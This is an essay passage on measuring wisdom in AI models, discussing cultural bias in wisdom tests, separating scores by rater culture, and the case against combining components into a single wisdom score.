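Any wisdom score depends on an idea of a wise answer that may belong to one culture or one theory. Kaman and colleagues designed their drawings to be culturally neutral, yet they count the phrase "call the police" as concern for others. Where the police are corrupt or violent, a wise person might avoid calling them. Training AI on such a test could spread the test's values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research suggesting that Delphi, a model trained on five sets of moral questions, had principles that matched liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy above community.

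Wisdom tests correlate only weakly with one another in people, so an average of several tests may not measure a single quality. Ye and colleagues also warn that a psychological concept may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. Researchers would have to show that humility, perspective-taking and the other components of wisdom correlate in models before they could justify combining them into one score.

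One reply is that some parts of wisdom depend less on culture than others. A test of calibration needn't favor anybody's values, because it can use predictions that can be checked, such as whether an agreement will last a year. But this reply doesn't apply to a test of how well an AI balances a mother's wishes against her son's, because cultures disagree about how much each should count.

Another way to address cultural bias is to recruit raters from several cultures and report each group's scores separately. If raters in India, Nigeria and Sweden all think an answer is foolish, cultural bias is a less likely explanation than if only one group does. Averaging the scores would hide any disagreement between the groups, which is the most useful information.

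A single score for wisdom can hide a dangerous weakness. A model that scores 90 for perspective-taking and 50 for admitting its own mistakes has the same average as one that scores 70 for both. Somebody who wants advice about a family quarrel might prefer the first, but a company that lets an agent manage its customer records should probably choose the second. Defenders of a single score can answer that developers and buyers want a simple way to compare models, and that without one they will go on comparing capability alone. But a separate score for each quality, with a minimum for the most important ones, would be more useful to both the person seeking advice and the company.
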